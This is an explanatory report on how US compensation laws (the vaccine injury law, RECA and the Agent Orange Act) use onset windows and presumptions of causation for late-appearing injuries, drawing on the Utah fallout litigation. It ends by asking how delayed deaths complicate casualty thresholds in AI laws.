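# Fixed onset windows and presumptions of causation in three US compensation laws, and their use for AI catastrophe thresholds

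## Why some laws decide in advance which late injuries count

A person who seeks compensation for an injury in the United States normally has to prove what caused it. Three federal laws relax that requirement for injuries that may appear days, years or decades after an exposure. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act covers vaccines, the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA) covers nuclear fallout and uranium work, and the Agent Orange Act covers the herbicides that American forces sprayed in the Vietnam War. Each law comes with a list of diseases and rules about time, and a claimant whose case fits them does not have to prove causation. Lawmakers now face a similar problem with artificial intelligence (AI), because some AI laws depend on how many people a disaster kills, and people can die of a disaster long after it happens.

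### A breast cancer 25 years after the fallout

Norma Jean Pollitt was a child in Cedar City, Utah, when the US government began testing atomic bombs in the open air in Nevada. She was 11 in 1953, apparently the year of the heaviest fallout on the towns downwind. In December 1978, when she was 36, doctors diagnosed her with breast cancer. She was one of 1,192 plaintiffs in *Allen v. United States*, a lawsuit against the government. A federal district judge in Utah decided 24 of the claims as test cases, including hers (Jenkins, 1984).

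By then it was well established that radiation causes cancer, but it was hard to show that radiation had caused her tumour. A breast cancer caused by radiation looks the same as one with any other cause, and women who never went near Nevada get breast cancer too. Jenkins contrasted this with gunshot wounds, and with acute radiation sickness, which a blood count can trace to its source. A gap of 25 years also allows a lot of time for other causes to act.

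The government had also not tracked the doses of individual residents, and the judge was not impressed by its later attempts to reconstruct them. He noticed that the calculations for one man included doses to his ovaries and uterus, and he thought the real dose might differ from the estimate by a factor of 2, 10, or 100 or more.

A few diseases do not present this problem. Schachtman Law's *Signature Diseases in the New Reference Manual* (2026) quotes the definition of a "signature disease" from the manual on scientific evidence that US judges use: a disease that does not occur without exposure to a particular agent. Diagnosing a signature disease therefore largely proves its cause, but most cancers are not signature diseases.

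### Whether it can cause the disease, and whether it caused this one

A plaintiff who blames a toxic substance for a disease must prove both general causation, that the substance can cause the disease, and specific (or individual) causation, that it caused the disease in this plaintiff (Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, *Differential Etiology*). The scientific evidence usually comes from studies of groups. Epidemiology is the study of disease in populations, and Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) state in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* that a finding about one plaintiff is beyond its limits. Courts have long made such findings anyway, by reasoning from probabilities.

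That works fairly well when an exposure multiplies the risk many times. Green and colleagues cite British research from the 1950s in which people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about 10 times the rate of nonsmokers. About nine in ten of the smokers' lung cancer deaths would not have happened at the nonsmokers' rate, so a court that blames cigarettes for any one smoker's death from the disease will rarely be wrong.

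Fallout was a weaker cause. A survey of Mormons in southern Utah, which Jenkins used throughout his opinion, found 27 breast cancers among women between 1972 and 1980, where ordinary rates would have produced 14.2. The 14.2 are background cases, the ones that would have occurred without the exposure. The remaining 12.8 are excess cases. They make up 47% of the total, and nobody could tell which of the 27 women they were. (The percentage is rough. It assumes that fallout only added cases and did not bring forward cancers that were coming anyway.)

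A civil plaintiff must show that her claim is more likely true than not, so on those figures alone a woman picked at random from the 27 would narrowly lose. Pollitt won because the judge also considered studies of the Japanese bomb survivors and other irradiated groups. These showed that girls between 10 and 19 ran a much higher risk than older women, and that the resulting breast cancers appeared about 24 or 25 years later on average.

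Daisy Lou Prince lived in Cedar City from 1952 to 1959, developed a lymphoma 24 years after the 1953 fallout, and died of it. Her family's claim failed, although the raw share of excess cases was higher for her type of disease. The survey found 6 lymphatic cancers among women where it expected 1.9, so about two thirds were excess. But six is a small number, the excess appeared only among women and only in the later years of the survey, and the Japanese data on lymphoma were less striking than those on leukaemia. Jenkins may well have been right about both women. Still, their cancers arose in the same town about 25 years after the same fallout. It took a trial to distinguish between them, and it is hard to see how either family could have predicted the result.

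The trial was also slow and expensive. It ran from September to December 1982, with 98 witnesses and more than 1,692 exhibits. When the decision came in May 1984, ten of the 24 claims succeeded, and more than 1,100 plaintiffs were still waiting. Ball (1985) observed in *The Problems and Prospects of Fashioning a Remedy for Radiation Injury Plaintiffs* that people with radiation injuries may never be able to show more than an indirect link between the radiation and their illness, through a doctor's opinion or a statistical rise in disease where they lived.

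The government ultimately won the case on immunity rather than causation. In *Allen v. United States*, Logan (1987), writing for the federal appeals court, reversed the nine final judgments against the government because the law shields officials' discretionary decisions from suit. He left the causation findings alone. Pollitt's claim was apparently not among the nine, since her death in 1983 had left her damages unsettled, but the ruling covered all the conduct the plaintiffs challenged. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case (LSU Law, *Atomic Fallout Cases*). Logan noted that Congress could still provide a remedy, and it did so in 1990.

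### What a presumption does

Jenkins had already held that if a negligent defendant puts an identifiable group at risk of radiation injury, and a member of the group develops a disease consistent with that hazard, the court may infer that the hazard caused it unless the defendant persuades the court otherwise. The plaintiff had to show a probable exposure above natural levels, a type of injury radiation is known to cause, and residence near the test site in the right years. Other facts could help, such as a plausible delay between exposure and disease. But the judge still had to weigh all of this afresh for every claimant.

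A legislature can list in advance the facts a claimant must prove, instead of leaving the evidence to be weighed in each case. Such a rule, called a presumption of causation, treats an injury as the result of an exposure once the claimant proves those facts, without requiring proof of the causal link itself. *Veterans Affairs*, a 2014 Congressional Research Service report, describes the general form as proving fact A to establish fact B. If the veteran proves A (say, that a listed disease appeared within the stated time), the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accepts B (that military service caused it). Congress first created such a presumption for veterans in 1921, for tuberculosis and "neuropsychiatric disease" within two years of leaving the forces, because the link to service became harder to prove with every year after the war.

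Some presumptions are rebuttable, meaning that the other side can defeat them with evidence of another cause. Under an early regulation for veterans of the First World War, a chronic disease that appeared within a year of discharge counted as a result of service unless the evidence pointed to another cause, such as an illness or injury after discharge. The presumptions in the vaccine law and the Agent Orange Act are also rebuttable.

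The other side cannot rebut a conclusive presumption. RECA's presumption is conclusive in practice, although the Act does not use the term. Glen Hunt, another of the 24 in *Allen*, had pancreatic cancer and smoked up to two packs of cigarettes a day. Jenkins rejected that claim, largely because of the smoking. Pancreatic cancer is now on RECA's list, and nothing in the Act lets the government contest a claim because the person smoked.

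In RECA's findings, the U.S. Congress says that fallout is "presumed to have generated an excess of cancers" among the people exposed. This describes a group, but the payments go to individuals. Congress gave up on identifying which members of the group the fallout had harmed, so some of the money will reach people who would have had cancer anyway.

### The three laws

Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986. It covers people of any age who have received a vaccine on a federal list. Its Vaccine Injury Table lists injuries for each vaccine and the time within which each injury must begin. A tax on vaccine doses pays for the awards. Special masters, who are judicial officers of the US Court of Federal Claims, decide the cases, and the Secretary of Health and Human Services is the opposing party.

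RECA, enacted in 1990, covers people who lived downwind of atomic tests, test participants, uranium workers and, since 2025, people who lived near certain sites with waste from the wartime atomic bomb programme. The Attorney General decides the claims. A separate federal fund pays uranium workers, and a Treasury trust fund pays everyone else.

The Agent Orange Act of 1991 covers veterans who served in Vietnam. The VA decides the claims and pays the compensation from federal money. A veteran does not have to prove contact with the herbicide, because the law also presumes it.

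### Five time limits that are easy to confuse

Latency is the delay between an exposure and the appearance of the disease. Both ends of the delay can be hard to date. A tumour grows for years from one or a few cells before anyone can detect it, so a drafter has to choose whether the delay ends at the first symptom or at the diagnosis. The start is hard to date when the exposure went on for years. In *Allen*, Jenkins could only put the latency of a farmer's melanoma, diagnosed in 1967, at between 9 and 16 years.

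Diseases also differ greatly in when they appear. In the studies before the court, extra leukaemias often appeared 3 to 5 years after exposure and began to decline within 15 years. Extra breast cancers started within 10 years and continued to appear for more than 30 years after that.

A compensation law can set several kinds of time limit. An exposure period sets the dates between which a person must have been exposed, and often for how long. Under RECA, for instance, most downwind residents must have spent a year in a listed area between January 1951 and November 1962. Minimum latency is the shortest delay between exposure and disease that the law accepts, and it excludes diseases that appeared too soon for the exposure to have caused them. Latest onset is the longest delay the law accepts. According to the Congressional Research Service, nearly all veterans' presumptions had such a limit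 until the late 1970s, typically one year after discharge. In 1992, Congress repealed a 40-year limit for veterans exposed to radiation. Where a law sets a latest onset, the onset window is the time in which the first symptom must appear.

A filing deadline, the last day for bringing a claim, has nothing to do with biology. Nor does a programme's end date, after which there may be no one left to decide a claim and no fund to pay it.

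| Time limit | Vaccine Injury Act | RECA | Agent Orange Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure period | No; the exposure is a dated dose | Yes | Yes, dates of service |
| Minimum latency | For some injuries | Yes, except for uranium workers | No |
| Latest onset | Yes | No | For a few diseases |
| Filing deadline | Yes, running from the first symptom or death | Yes, a calendar date | No |
| Programme end date | No | Yes | No |

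The confusion matters because a filing deadline can have the same effect as a limit on onset. RECA sets no latest onset, so a cancer that appears 60 years after the fallout can qualify just as one that appears after 10 years can. But the U.S. Congress bars every claim filed after 31 December 2027. Someone exposed as a baby in 1962 who falls ill in 2028 will get nothing. For her, the deadline amounts to a latest onset of about 65 years, a figure with no medical basis. The vaccine law avoids this problem because its deadline for an injury runs from the first symptom.

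RECA's trust fund and the Attorney General's duties under the Act both end on 31 December 2028, one year after the filing deadline. The Attorney General may take twelve months to decide a claim, so a person who files on the last day could be refused just as the office that would review the refusal stops work.

### Late deaths and AI thresholds

An AI catastrophe threshold is the number of deaths or injuries, or the amount of damage, at which an AI law treats a harm as catastrophic or critical. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models contains one. Such a threshold is fairly easy to apply to an explosion, because the deaths can be counted within days. If an AI system instead helps someone release a substance that causes cancer, the total depends on when officials count, and it has to exclude people who would have fallen ill anyway. The Utah survey ran into both difficulties. Between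 1958 and 1966 it found 8 breast cancers among women where it expected 8.8, so an official who stopped counting in 1966 would have recorded no excess. The excess of about 13 cases appeared between 1972 and 1980. A threshold has one advantage over a compensation claim, since officials may need to know only the size of the excess and not who the victims are. But with a threshold of ten cases, the result would have depended on the estimate that 14.2 cases would have occurred anyway. An estimate of 18 would have put the excess below the threshold.

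## Defining exposure and the shortest delay that counts: the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act

RECA claimants must show where they were, when and for how long, and provide a diagnosis of a listed disease that began late enough to qualify. Except in some miners' cases, they do not have to show how much radiation they received. The table gives the Act's separate rules for four groups, as the U.S. Congress last amended them in July 2025. The fourth group lived near waste from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

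| | Downwinders | Test participants | Uranium workers | Residents near Manhattan Project waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Utah, Idaho, New Mexico; six Arizona counties; five Nevada counties and part of a sixth | On site at a US atmospheric test | Mines and mills in 11 states | 40 ZIP codes in Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska |
| Dates | 21 January 1951 to 6 November 1962 (from 24 September 1944 in New Mexico) | Before 1963 | 1942 to 1990 | After 1 January 1949 |
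| Length of presence | 1 year, or all of 30 June to 31 July 1962 | One test | 1 year of work, or a set dose for miners | 2 years |
| Shortest delay from first exposure | 2 years for leukaemia, 5 years for other cancers | Same as downwinders | None | 2 years |
| Payment | $100,000 | $100,000, less VA payments for the same illness | $100,000 | At least $50,000 to a living claimant, $25,000 to survivors |

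### Place, dates and length of presence

The downwind area has grown in stages. In 1990 the U.S. Congress listed eight counties in Utah, five counties and part of a sixth in Nevada, and the corner of Arizona north of the Grand Canyon. In 2000 it added two Utah counties and replaced the Arizona corner with five named counties. This replacement apparently left out some of the original territory, because a Justice Department notice in the Federal Register (2004) describes a 2002 law as "re-inserting" a downwinder area.

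The 2025 amendments revived the programme, which had lapsed in 2024, and extended coverage to all of Utah, Idaho and New Mexico. New Mexico's downwinders had never qualified before, although the first atomic bomb exploded in the state in July 1945, as Kimball (2025) reports in *Republican Spending Bill Revives Program for Radiation Victims*. People in Las Vegas and in communities near former weapons sites in Ohio, New York, Pennsylvania and Washington still do not qualify.

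The time requirements also produce anomalies. A downwinder normally must have spent a year in the area, but one particular month in 1962 is enough. Someone who spent only that month in southern Utah can therefore qualify, but someone who was there only for the first eleven months of 1953, apparently the worst year for fallout, cannot.

For the Manhattan Project waste areas, the Act sets a start date but no end date. A person counts as present if they lived, worked or went to school in a listed ZIP code. Read literally, the rule treats a person who moved to one of the Missouri ZIP codes in 2015 and developed colon cancer in 2019 the same as a person who lived there throughout the 1950s.

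The uranium rules cover miners, mill workers, ore drivers, drillers who took rock samples, and people who cleaned up the sites. A miner with less than a year's work can qualify by proving exposure to 40 "working level months" of radiation. One working level month is the exposure from a month of work in air containing a standard concentration of the radioactive particles that radon produces as it decays.

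### Disease, age and documents

Downwinders and test participants share a disease list that covers leukaemia, multiple myeloma, most lymphomas, and cancers that began in any of 16 organs. The list for waste areas adds bone and kidney cancer. Uranium workers have a different list, which includes lung cancer, lung scarring, dust diseases of the lungs, kidney cancer, and chronic kidney disease.

Congress copied the original list of 13 downwinder diseases from a 1988 law for veterans exposed to radiation, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act Amendments of 1999* (2000), and the veterans' list was based on a scientific review from 1980. The 1990 Act also attached personal conditions to many of the diseases. Thyroid cancer counted only if the person was exposed by age 20, and breast cancer only if the person was exposed before 40. People with pancreatic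 cancer could not claim if they smoked heavily or drank a lot of coffee.

In 1997 three radiation experts, Arthur Upton, John Samet and Duncan Thomas, advised Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah to remove these conditions, citing newer evidence. Congress removed nearly all of them in 2000. It kept one for liver cancer, which does not qualify if the patient shows signs of cirrhosis or hepatitis B. The change made the rule easier to apply but less sensitive to other possible causes of a particular person's cancer.

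The age rules for leukaemia are inconsistent. In 1990 one paragraph required one year's presence for people first exposed before the age of 21, and another required two years' presence for people first exposed after 20, so together they covered everyone. In 2025 Congress dropped the age condition from the first paragraph, so a downwinder of any age can now claim for leukaemia. But the new section on Manhattan Project waste, section 5A, contains only the rule for people first exposed after 20, which looks more like a copying error than a decision to exclude children. A girl who started school in a listed ZIP code at six and developed leukaemia at 15 cannot claim for it, although her schooling counts as presence and the Act would compensate her for thyroid cancer. The 1997 experts had advised Congress to drop the requirement that exposure begin after 20.

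Section 5A also covers "any leukemia", which includes chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a form the main downwinder list excludes. That exclusion has a scientific basis, because the National Research Council's *Expanding RECA Eligibility* (2005) notes that a 2003 government review lacked the data to relate this form of leukaemia to radiation dose. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 still excluded it from the waste provisions, but the enacted text does not.

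The last check is of the claimant's documents. The Justice Department's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* summary (2025) describes procedures that rely on existing records so that claims cost little to make or decide. A downwinder submits proof of residence and medical records. A resident near the waste can prove residence with a housing record from the time, or a document from an employer or government body. The Act requires the Attorney General to resolve reasonable doubt in the claimant's favour, and a person whose claim fails may resubmit it up to three times.

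### Two years or five

For downwinders and test participants exposed to fallout, RECA covers leukaemia only if it began at least two years after first exposure, and any other listed cancer only if it began at least five years after.

Suppose a woman was first exposed to fallout in January 1955, when she moved to Utah, and developed thyroid cancer in December 1958, three years and eleven months later. She does not qualify, because the required five years would not have passed until January 1960. If she had instead moved to one of the listed ZIP codes in Missouri in January 1955, the same cancer would qualify, because she would have completed both the two years' presence and the two-year delay in January 1957.

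The two-year delay in section 5A rarely matters as a separate minimum latency. The disease must follow two years of presence, so a claimant who meets that condition will nearly always have met the delay too.

The Act does not explain any of these figures, but those for fallout are consistent with the delays in the *Allen* evidence, which were often three to five years for leukaemia and up to ten for the first extra breast cancers. Most of what scientists know about the timing and size of these risks comes from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. The two-year minimum for leukaemia falls slightly before the excess usually starts, and the five-year minimum for other cancers allows for solid tumours at the early end of the range. These minimums are sensible if the aim is to exclude only implausible cases. The three experts told Senator Hatch to keep the two-year minimum, and their list of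 restrictions to remove did not include the five-year one.

There is no such support for using two years for every cancer in the waste areas. The Act's findings discuss fallout and uranium mining but do not mention the waste. The two-year figure was in a bill that the Senate passed in 2024. Its drafters may have extended the leukaemia figure to the whole list, or matched the delay to the two years of presence. It is hard to think of a biological reason why a thyroid cancer should need five years after fallout but only two near buried waste. If anything, the delay near waste should be longer, because a person who absorbs a dose slowly has received little of it in the first two years.

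The World Trade Center Health Program sets its minimum latencies more carefully. According to a Congressional Research Service comparison of federal programmes, Congress authorised it in January 2011, and it treats people made ill by the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its administrator's policy, as revised in 2015, required a latency of at least 11 years for mesothelioma (a cancer that asbestos causes), 4 years for most solid tumours, 2.5 years for thyroid cancer, 1 year for most childhood cancers and 0.4 years, or about five months, for leukaemias and lymphomas. The policy also gave a basis for each number. The mesothelioma figure came from observed cases after asbestos exposure, while those for thyroid cancer, leukaemia and most solid tumours came from low estimates in models of radiation risk.

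The woman with thyroid cancer would pass that test with more than a year to spare. So the five-year rule for downwinders may well be too strict for thyroid cancer, and two years is not an absurd figure for that disease. It is much less convincing for colon or stomach cancer. The New York programme can use short minimums partly because a doctor must still judge that the exposure was substantially likely to have been a significant factor in the illness, whereas under RECA the timing, place and diagnosis are enough.

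### The old 30-year limit for leukaemia

RECA once also set a latest onset for one cancer, leukaemia. Under the 1990 Act, it had to appear between 2 and 30 years after first exposure, whether the person was exposed as a child or as an adult. Congress followed the 1997 advice to Senator Hatch and removed the 30-year limit for both groups in the *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act Amendments of 2000*, which became law on 10 July of that year. It kept the two-year minimum.

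An upper limit made some sense for leukaemia, because the excess of cases in the studies presented to the *Allen* court began to decline within 15 years. But when the Act was passed in October 1990, the window had already closed for everyone first exposed before October 1960. For someone first exposed in January 1951, it had closed in January 1981, almost ten years before the Act. Except for people first exposed to the fallout in the summer of 1962, the limit could therefore only determine which past illnesses qualified.

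Removing it probably brought in many background cases along with a few late excess ones. A leukaemia that appears 50 years after the last test is much less likely to be due to fallout than one that appears after 8 years, but the Act now pays the same for both.

### Calculating a probability for each worker

Congress chose a different method for people who worked in nuclear weapons production. The Energy Employees Occupational Illness Compensation Program Act of 2000, usually called EEOICPA, asks how likely it is that radiation caused the individual worker's cancer. (It also pays an extra $50,000 to some uranium workers with successful RECA claims, according to the Justice Department.)

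The National Research Council sets out the steps. A federal research institute first reconstructs the worker's radiation dose from whatever records survive. A computer program then estimates the excess relative risk, or ERR, for that dose. This is the extra risk from radiation divided by the ordinary risk of the same cancer, and it depends on the type of cancer, the person's sex, and the age at exposure and at diagnosis. The last step turns the ERR into a probability of causation:

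Probability of causation = ERR ÷ (1 + ERR)

If radiation adds a risk equal to the ordinary one, the ERR is 1 and the probability is 50%. If it adds ten times the ordinary risk, the probability is 10 ÷ 11, or 91%. The 47% figure for breast cancer in southern Utah comes from the same arithmetic. This probability is the share of cancers due to radiation in a large group of similar people. The program assigns that share to one member of the group, so some scientists prefer the term "assigned share".

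The Council worked through the case of a man born in January 1951 who spent the whole of 1952 in Custer County, Idaho, drank one to three glasses of milk a day, and learned in 2004 that he had thyroid cancer. Cows that graze on contaminated grass pass radioactive iodine into their milk, and the thyroid absorbs it. His estimated dose was 0.32 gray (a unit of absorbed radiation), and the probability of causation was 67%. When the Council changed his year of birth to 1931, the dose fell to 0.036 gray and the probability to 4%.

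RECA did not cover Idaho when the Council published this example, so neither man could have claimed compensation. It now does, and both would get $100,000. They lived in the same place for the same year and later had the same disease, and RECA bases eligibility only on these facts.

The doses in these examples are very uncertain. The younger man's estimate ranged from 0.032 to 5.2 gray, a factor of about 160. EEOICPA deals with uncertainty by favouring the worker. As the Council described the rule in 2005, a claim fails only if there is at least a 99% chance that the true probability of causation is below 50%. Even the older man might pass, because the Council's figures imply roughly a 1% chance that his true dose was at least 28 times the estimate. At 28 times the estimate, his probability of causation would be about 54% if risk rises in proportion to dose.

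This generosity has the awkward effect of favoring people whose doses are less certain. The Council imagined two people with the same cancer and the same best estimate of 40%. One lived near a fallout monitoring station and has a range from 35% to 45%. The other lived far from a station and has a range from 25% to 55%. Only the second gets paid, because the government knows less about that person's dose. The same thing happens with cancers whose link to radiation is poorly understood.

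A fixed cut-off also treats nearly identical people very differently, since someone at 51% is paid in full and someone at 49% gets nothing. A British scheme for nuclear workers, which began in 1982, reduces this difference with a sliding scale that starts partial payment at 20% and full payment at 50%. By the time of the Council's report, the scheme had assessed over 1,000 claims and paid 97, and more than half of the paid claims were below 50%.

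The Council reports a more basic objection from the statistician James Robins. Epidemiology alone cannot determine the probability of causation, because it depends on how radiation produces cancer, which nobody fully understands. An employer could also keep every worker's probability low by spreading the same total dose over more people. The number of cancers might not fall, but no one would qualify for compensation.

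### Doses or lines on a map

The main objection to RECA's method is that its boundaries do not match the pattern of fallout. The Council calculated the thyroid dose in every Utah county for another imaginary person, a boy born in 1948 who stayed in one county throughout the Nevada tests and regularly drank local milk. The doses ranged from 30 thousandths of a gray in part of Iron County to 210 thousandths in Washington County. RECA covered both places but left out other Utah counties with higher doses than some it included. The Council also found places in other states with higher doses than covered Utah counties.

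Iron County contains Cedar City, where Norma Jean Pollitt and Daisy Lou Prince lived. The county's low figure shows that county of residence is a poor guide to dose. It does not rule out harm from fallout there, because the calculation covers only the thyroid and one pattern of milk drinking.

In a companion summary, *Assessment of the Scientific Information for the Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program* (2005), the Council advised Congress to use the probability of causation for all new fallout claims, wherever in the United States the person had lived. A government agency would first calculate which diseases, places and ages had any realistic chance of success, to spare other people a pointless application. The Council thought fallout was unlikely to have been a substantial cause of most claimants' cancers and expected few new claims to succeed.

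In 2025 Congress instead covered the whole of Utah, which ended the inconsistency between Utah counties, but it also drew new lines around 40 ZIP codes. The Post Office introduced ZIP codes only in 1963, so residents from the 1950s have to match an old address to a later postal map. An Idaho senator's column, *Redoing RECA*, shows the political pressure to expand coverage. The senator welcomed the Council's criticism of "arbitrary geographic boundaries" but also asked Congress to add Idaho without waiting for the new scientific standards.

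The defence of RECA's method is that individual doses are expensive to reconstruct and often impossible to verify. The Council's own report supports this. Outside a limited region around Nevada, there were never more than 95 fallout monitoring stations for the country's more than 3,000 counties, so most dose estimates rely on interpolation between distant measurements. A claimant would also have to remember how much milk they drank as a child and where it came from.

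RECA's experience with uranium miners supports the same conclusion. The 1990 Act did require miners to prove a minimum dose: 200 working level months for nonsmokers, and 300 or 500 for smokers, depending on their age when they fell ill. But a presidential committee reported in 1995 that there were no exposure measurements for 90% of the years covered in government-sponsored mines. The Justice Department still wanted a formula that took account of dose, age, smoking and time since exposure. The House Judiciary Committee replied that most miners' records would lack at least one of these, and Congress cut the requirement to 40 working level months in 2000. Two years later, it let miners qualify with a year's work and no proof of dose.

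This is a good argument against asking each claimant for a dose, but a weaker defence of the particular boundaries. The Council produced its county figures with an existing calculator, and Congress could have used similar estimates to choose the counties without asking claimants for any extra documents. The estimates would have been rough, and in 2005 the calculator covered only radioactive iodine and the thyroid, but a rough dose estimate is probably a better guide to risk than a county line chosen without one. Congress had a practical reason to avoid choosing counties this way. The Council warned that extending coverage consistently might bring in counties throughout most of the United States, and the other way to be consistent was to remove people the Act already covered.

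## Setting the earliest and latest onset when harm appears quickly: the Vaccine Injury Table

RECA measures delay in years, and for most claimants it sets only a minimum. The Vaccine Injury Table usually measures delay in hours or days and nearly always sets a maximum, because most of the injuries it covers begin soon after the dose. Exposure is also much easier to define by vaccination than by county or ZIP code, because a vaccination has a date and normally a written record.

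### What an entry contains

A typical entry in the eCFR's *Vaccine injury table*, the government's online text of the current rule, pairs seasonal flu vaccines with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sudden paralysis caused by damage to the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. The presumption applies only if the first symptom appears between 3 and 42 days after the dose. The Table has 14 injuries across 16 types of vaccine, according to The Straits Times' *US Health Secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*.

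The delay is measured from the vaccination to the first symptom, regardless of the date of diagnosis. Suppose a woman gets a flu vaccine on 1 October, notices weakness in her legs on 10 November, and learns on 20 November that she has Guillain-Barré syndrome. She meets the time limit because the weakness began 40 days after the dose. A rule based on the date of diagnosis would have excluded her, because she was diagnosed at 50 days. If she later died of the illness, her death would also count, however long it took, because the Table covers acute complications of a listed injury. If someone already had the condition before vaccination, the same window applies to the first sign that it had become significantly worse.

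Each injury also has a legal definition, and a case that does not meet it falls outside the Table even if the timing is right. For Guillain-Barré syndrome, the weakness must reach its worst point between 12 hours and 28 days after it starts, and then level off or improve without a significant relapse. A final diagnosis of any of more than 20 other listed conditions, such as botulism or multiple sclerosis, excludes the case.

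Some definitions contain time limits of their own. Rotavirus vaccine, which protects infants against a stomach infection, has an entry for intussusception, in which one piece of bowel slides inside the next, with an onset window of 1 to 21 days. The definition excludes cases that follow the third dose. It also excludes cases that began within 14 days after an infection known to cause intussusception, because that timing connects the injury to a rival cause.

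The Table omits some injuries that vaccines can cause. Seven population studies gave a high degree of confidence that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine raises the risk of seizures with fever. The Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) still left these seizures off, because children nearly always recover from them. The Act compensates an injury only if its effects last more than six months, it leads to both a hospital stay and surgery, or the person dies.

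### The windows of 1986 and the current ones

Congress wrote the first Table into the 1986 Act and let the Secretary change its injuries and onset times by regulation. The original is still in the U.S. Code's *Vaccine Injury Table*. This comparison covers most of the original entries and several that the Secretary added later.

| Injury | Vaccine | 1986 | Current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) | Pertussis, MMR, tetanus, inactivated polio | 24 hours | 4 hours |
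| Encephalopathy or encephalitis (brain dysfunction or inflammation) | Pertussis | 3 days | 72 hours |
| Encephalopathy or encephalitis | MMR | 15 days | 5 to 15 days |
| Encephalopathy or encephalitis | Tetanus without pertussis | 3 days | Not listed |
| Lasting seizure disorder | Pertussis, tetanus | 3 days | Not listed |
| Lasting seizure disorder | MMR | 15 days | Not listed |
| Paralytic polio in a vaccinated person | Live oral polio | 30 days, or 6 months with an immune deficiency | Same |
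| Brachial neuritis (nerve pain and weakness in the arm) | Tetanus | Not listed | 2 to 28 days |
| Chronic arthritis | Rubella | Not listed | 7 to 42 days |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome | Seasonal flu | Not listed | 3 to 42 days |
| Shoulder injury | Most injected vaccines | Not listed | 48 hours |
| Fainting | Most injected vaccines | Not listed | 1 hour |

The Secretary cut the limit for anaphylaxis from 24 hours to four in 1995. The reaction usually begins within minutes, and most people have symptoms within four hours. Foods, drugs and insect stings can also cause it, so under the old limit, someone who reacted to a wasp sting ten hours after a vaccination would have started with the presumption in their favour, and the government would have had to prove that the sting was to blame. The shorter limit probably excludes a few people whose late reactions were caused by the vaccine, but they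 can still bring an Off-Table claim and try to prove causation.

A window can also become stricter without changing length. The limit for encephalopathy after a pertussis (whooping cough) vaccine is still three days. Congress originally defined encephalopathy as any significant acquired abnormality, injury or impairment of the brain, and its examples included changes in consciousness that lasted six hours. The current definition generally requires the acute illness to last at least 24 hours, and the person must still be affected six months later. A child who was barely responsive for ten hours on the day after the injection could have met the old definition but would not meet the new one.

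None of the 1986 entries had a lower limit, so an encephalopathy that began an hour after an MMR injection counted just as much as one that began on the tenth day. Seven entries now have a lower limit, which makes sense where the injury needs time to develop, either because a weakened live virus has to multiply in the body or because the immune system has to build up a response. Allergic reactions, fainting and needle injuries can start at once, so their entries have only an upper limit. The seven lower limits serve the same purpose as RECA's two-year and five-year minimums, but they are measured in days.

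### The 2012 review and the principle favouring claimants

Most of the current Table dates from a 2017 rule that drew on a review by the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academy of Sciences. A committee of 16 experts considered eight vaccines and asked, for each suspected injury, whether the evidence supported a causal link. It went through more than 11,000 abstracts and examined 1,487 studies in depth.

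Besides epidemiology, the committee used mechanistic evidence from laboratory work, animal studies and individual patients, such as a patient whose tissue contained the vaccine virus. Strong mechanistic evidence was always enough for the committee to accept a link, even if population studies had found no increase in risk. This makes sense for rare injuries, because a vaccine can harm a few people without detectably changing the overall rate.

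The review and its follow-up covered 158 pairs of a vaccine and an injury:

| Conclusion about a causal link | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Evidence convincingly supports it | 14 |
| Evidence favours acceptance | 4 |
| Evidence favours rejection | 5 |
| Evidence is inadequate to accept or reject | 135 |

The experts could not decide on 85% of the pairs. One of the five links they rejected was between the MMR vaccine and autism. Of the 14 convincing links, 13 depended on strong mechanistic evidence, with weak or missing population data. Mechanistic evidence can help show that an injury is possible, but it is less useful for setting a window. Doctors are more likely to report an illness as a possible vaccine injury if it appears soon after the dose, so case reports may make typical delays look shorter than they are.

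The Secretary still had to decide what to do about the 135 pairs. HHS's *National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2017) describes how staff in nine working groups reviewed the findings and newer research, and how an advisory commission then considered their proposals. Where the evidence was inadequate, the Secretary kept the injuries already on the Table and added no others, with one exception. The law can therefore treat two people whose injuries have equally uncertain causes differently, because Congress or an earlier Secretary listed one injury and not the other.

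The exception was Guillain-Barré syndrome after seasonal flu vaccine. It depended on a principle that the Advisory Commission on Childhood Vaccines adopted in 2006. The commission wanted the Table to be scientifically credible, but where there was credible evidence both for and against a change, it wanted the Secretary to decide in favour of claimants whenever possible. The principle does not bind the Secretary, but it influenced several of the 2017 decisions on definitions and time limits.

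### Guillain-Barré syndrome: 3 to 42 days

Between 3,000 and 4,000 Americans get Guillain-Barré syndrome each year, and most recover fully. Doctors do not completely understand the cause, but they think an infection or another stimulus can lead the immune system to attack the nerves.

Suspicion that flu vaccines can cause Guillain-Barré syndrome dates from the swine flu campaign of 1976. In the six weeks after that vaccination, the risk of the syndrome was 9.2 times as high as in unvaccinated people. Most studies of later vaccines found no link. One exception, a study by Tamar Lasky and colleagues of the 1992–93 and 1993–94 flu seasons, suggested about one extra case per million vaccinated people in the six weeks after vaccination. The background rate among adults was 0.87 cases per million in any six-week period.

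The best evidence came from the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. Daniel Salmon and colleagues combined six studies that together covered 23 million vaccinated people, and found 1.6 excess cases per million in the six weeks after vaccination, or about 37 in total. The result held across age groups and definitions of the illness, and whether or not people had also received the seasonal vaccine.

The 2012 committee did not review the 1976 and 2009 vaccines, because they were made for pandemics. It found the evidence on the seasonal vaccine inadequate. HHS listed the syndrome anyway, more because of the limits of research than because of any new finding. Every seasonal vaccine since the 2010–11 season has contained the H1N1 strain, but the other ingredients change from year to year, and each new combination might not be monitored as closely as the 2009 vaccine was. A study of one million people would probably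 find about one background case in six weeks, and perhaps one or two more if the vaccine were as risky as the 2009 one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

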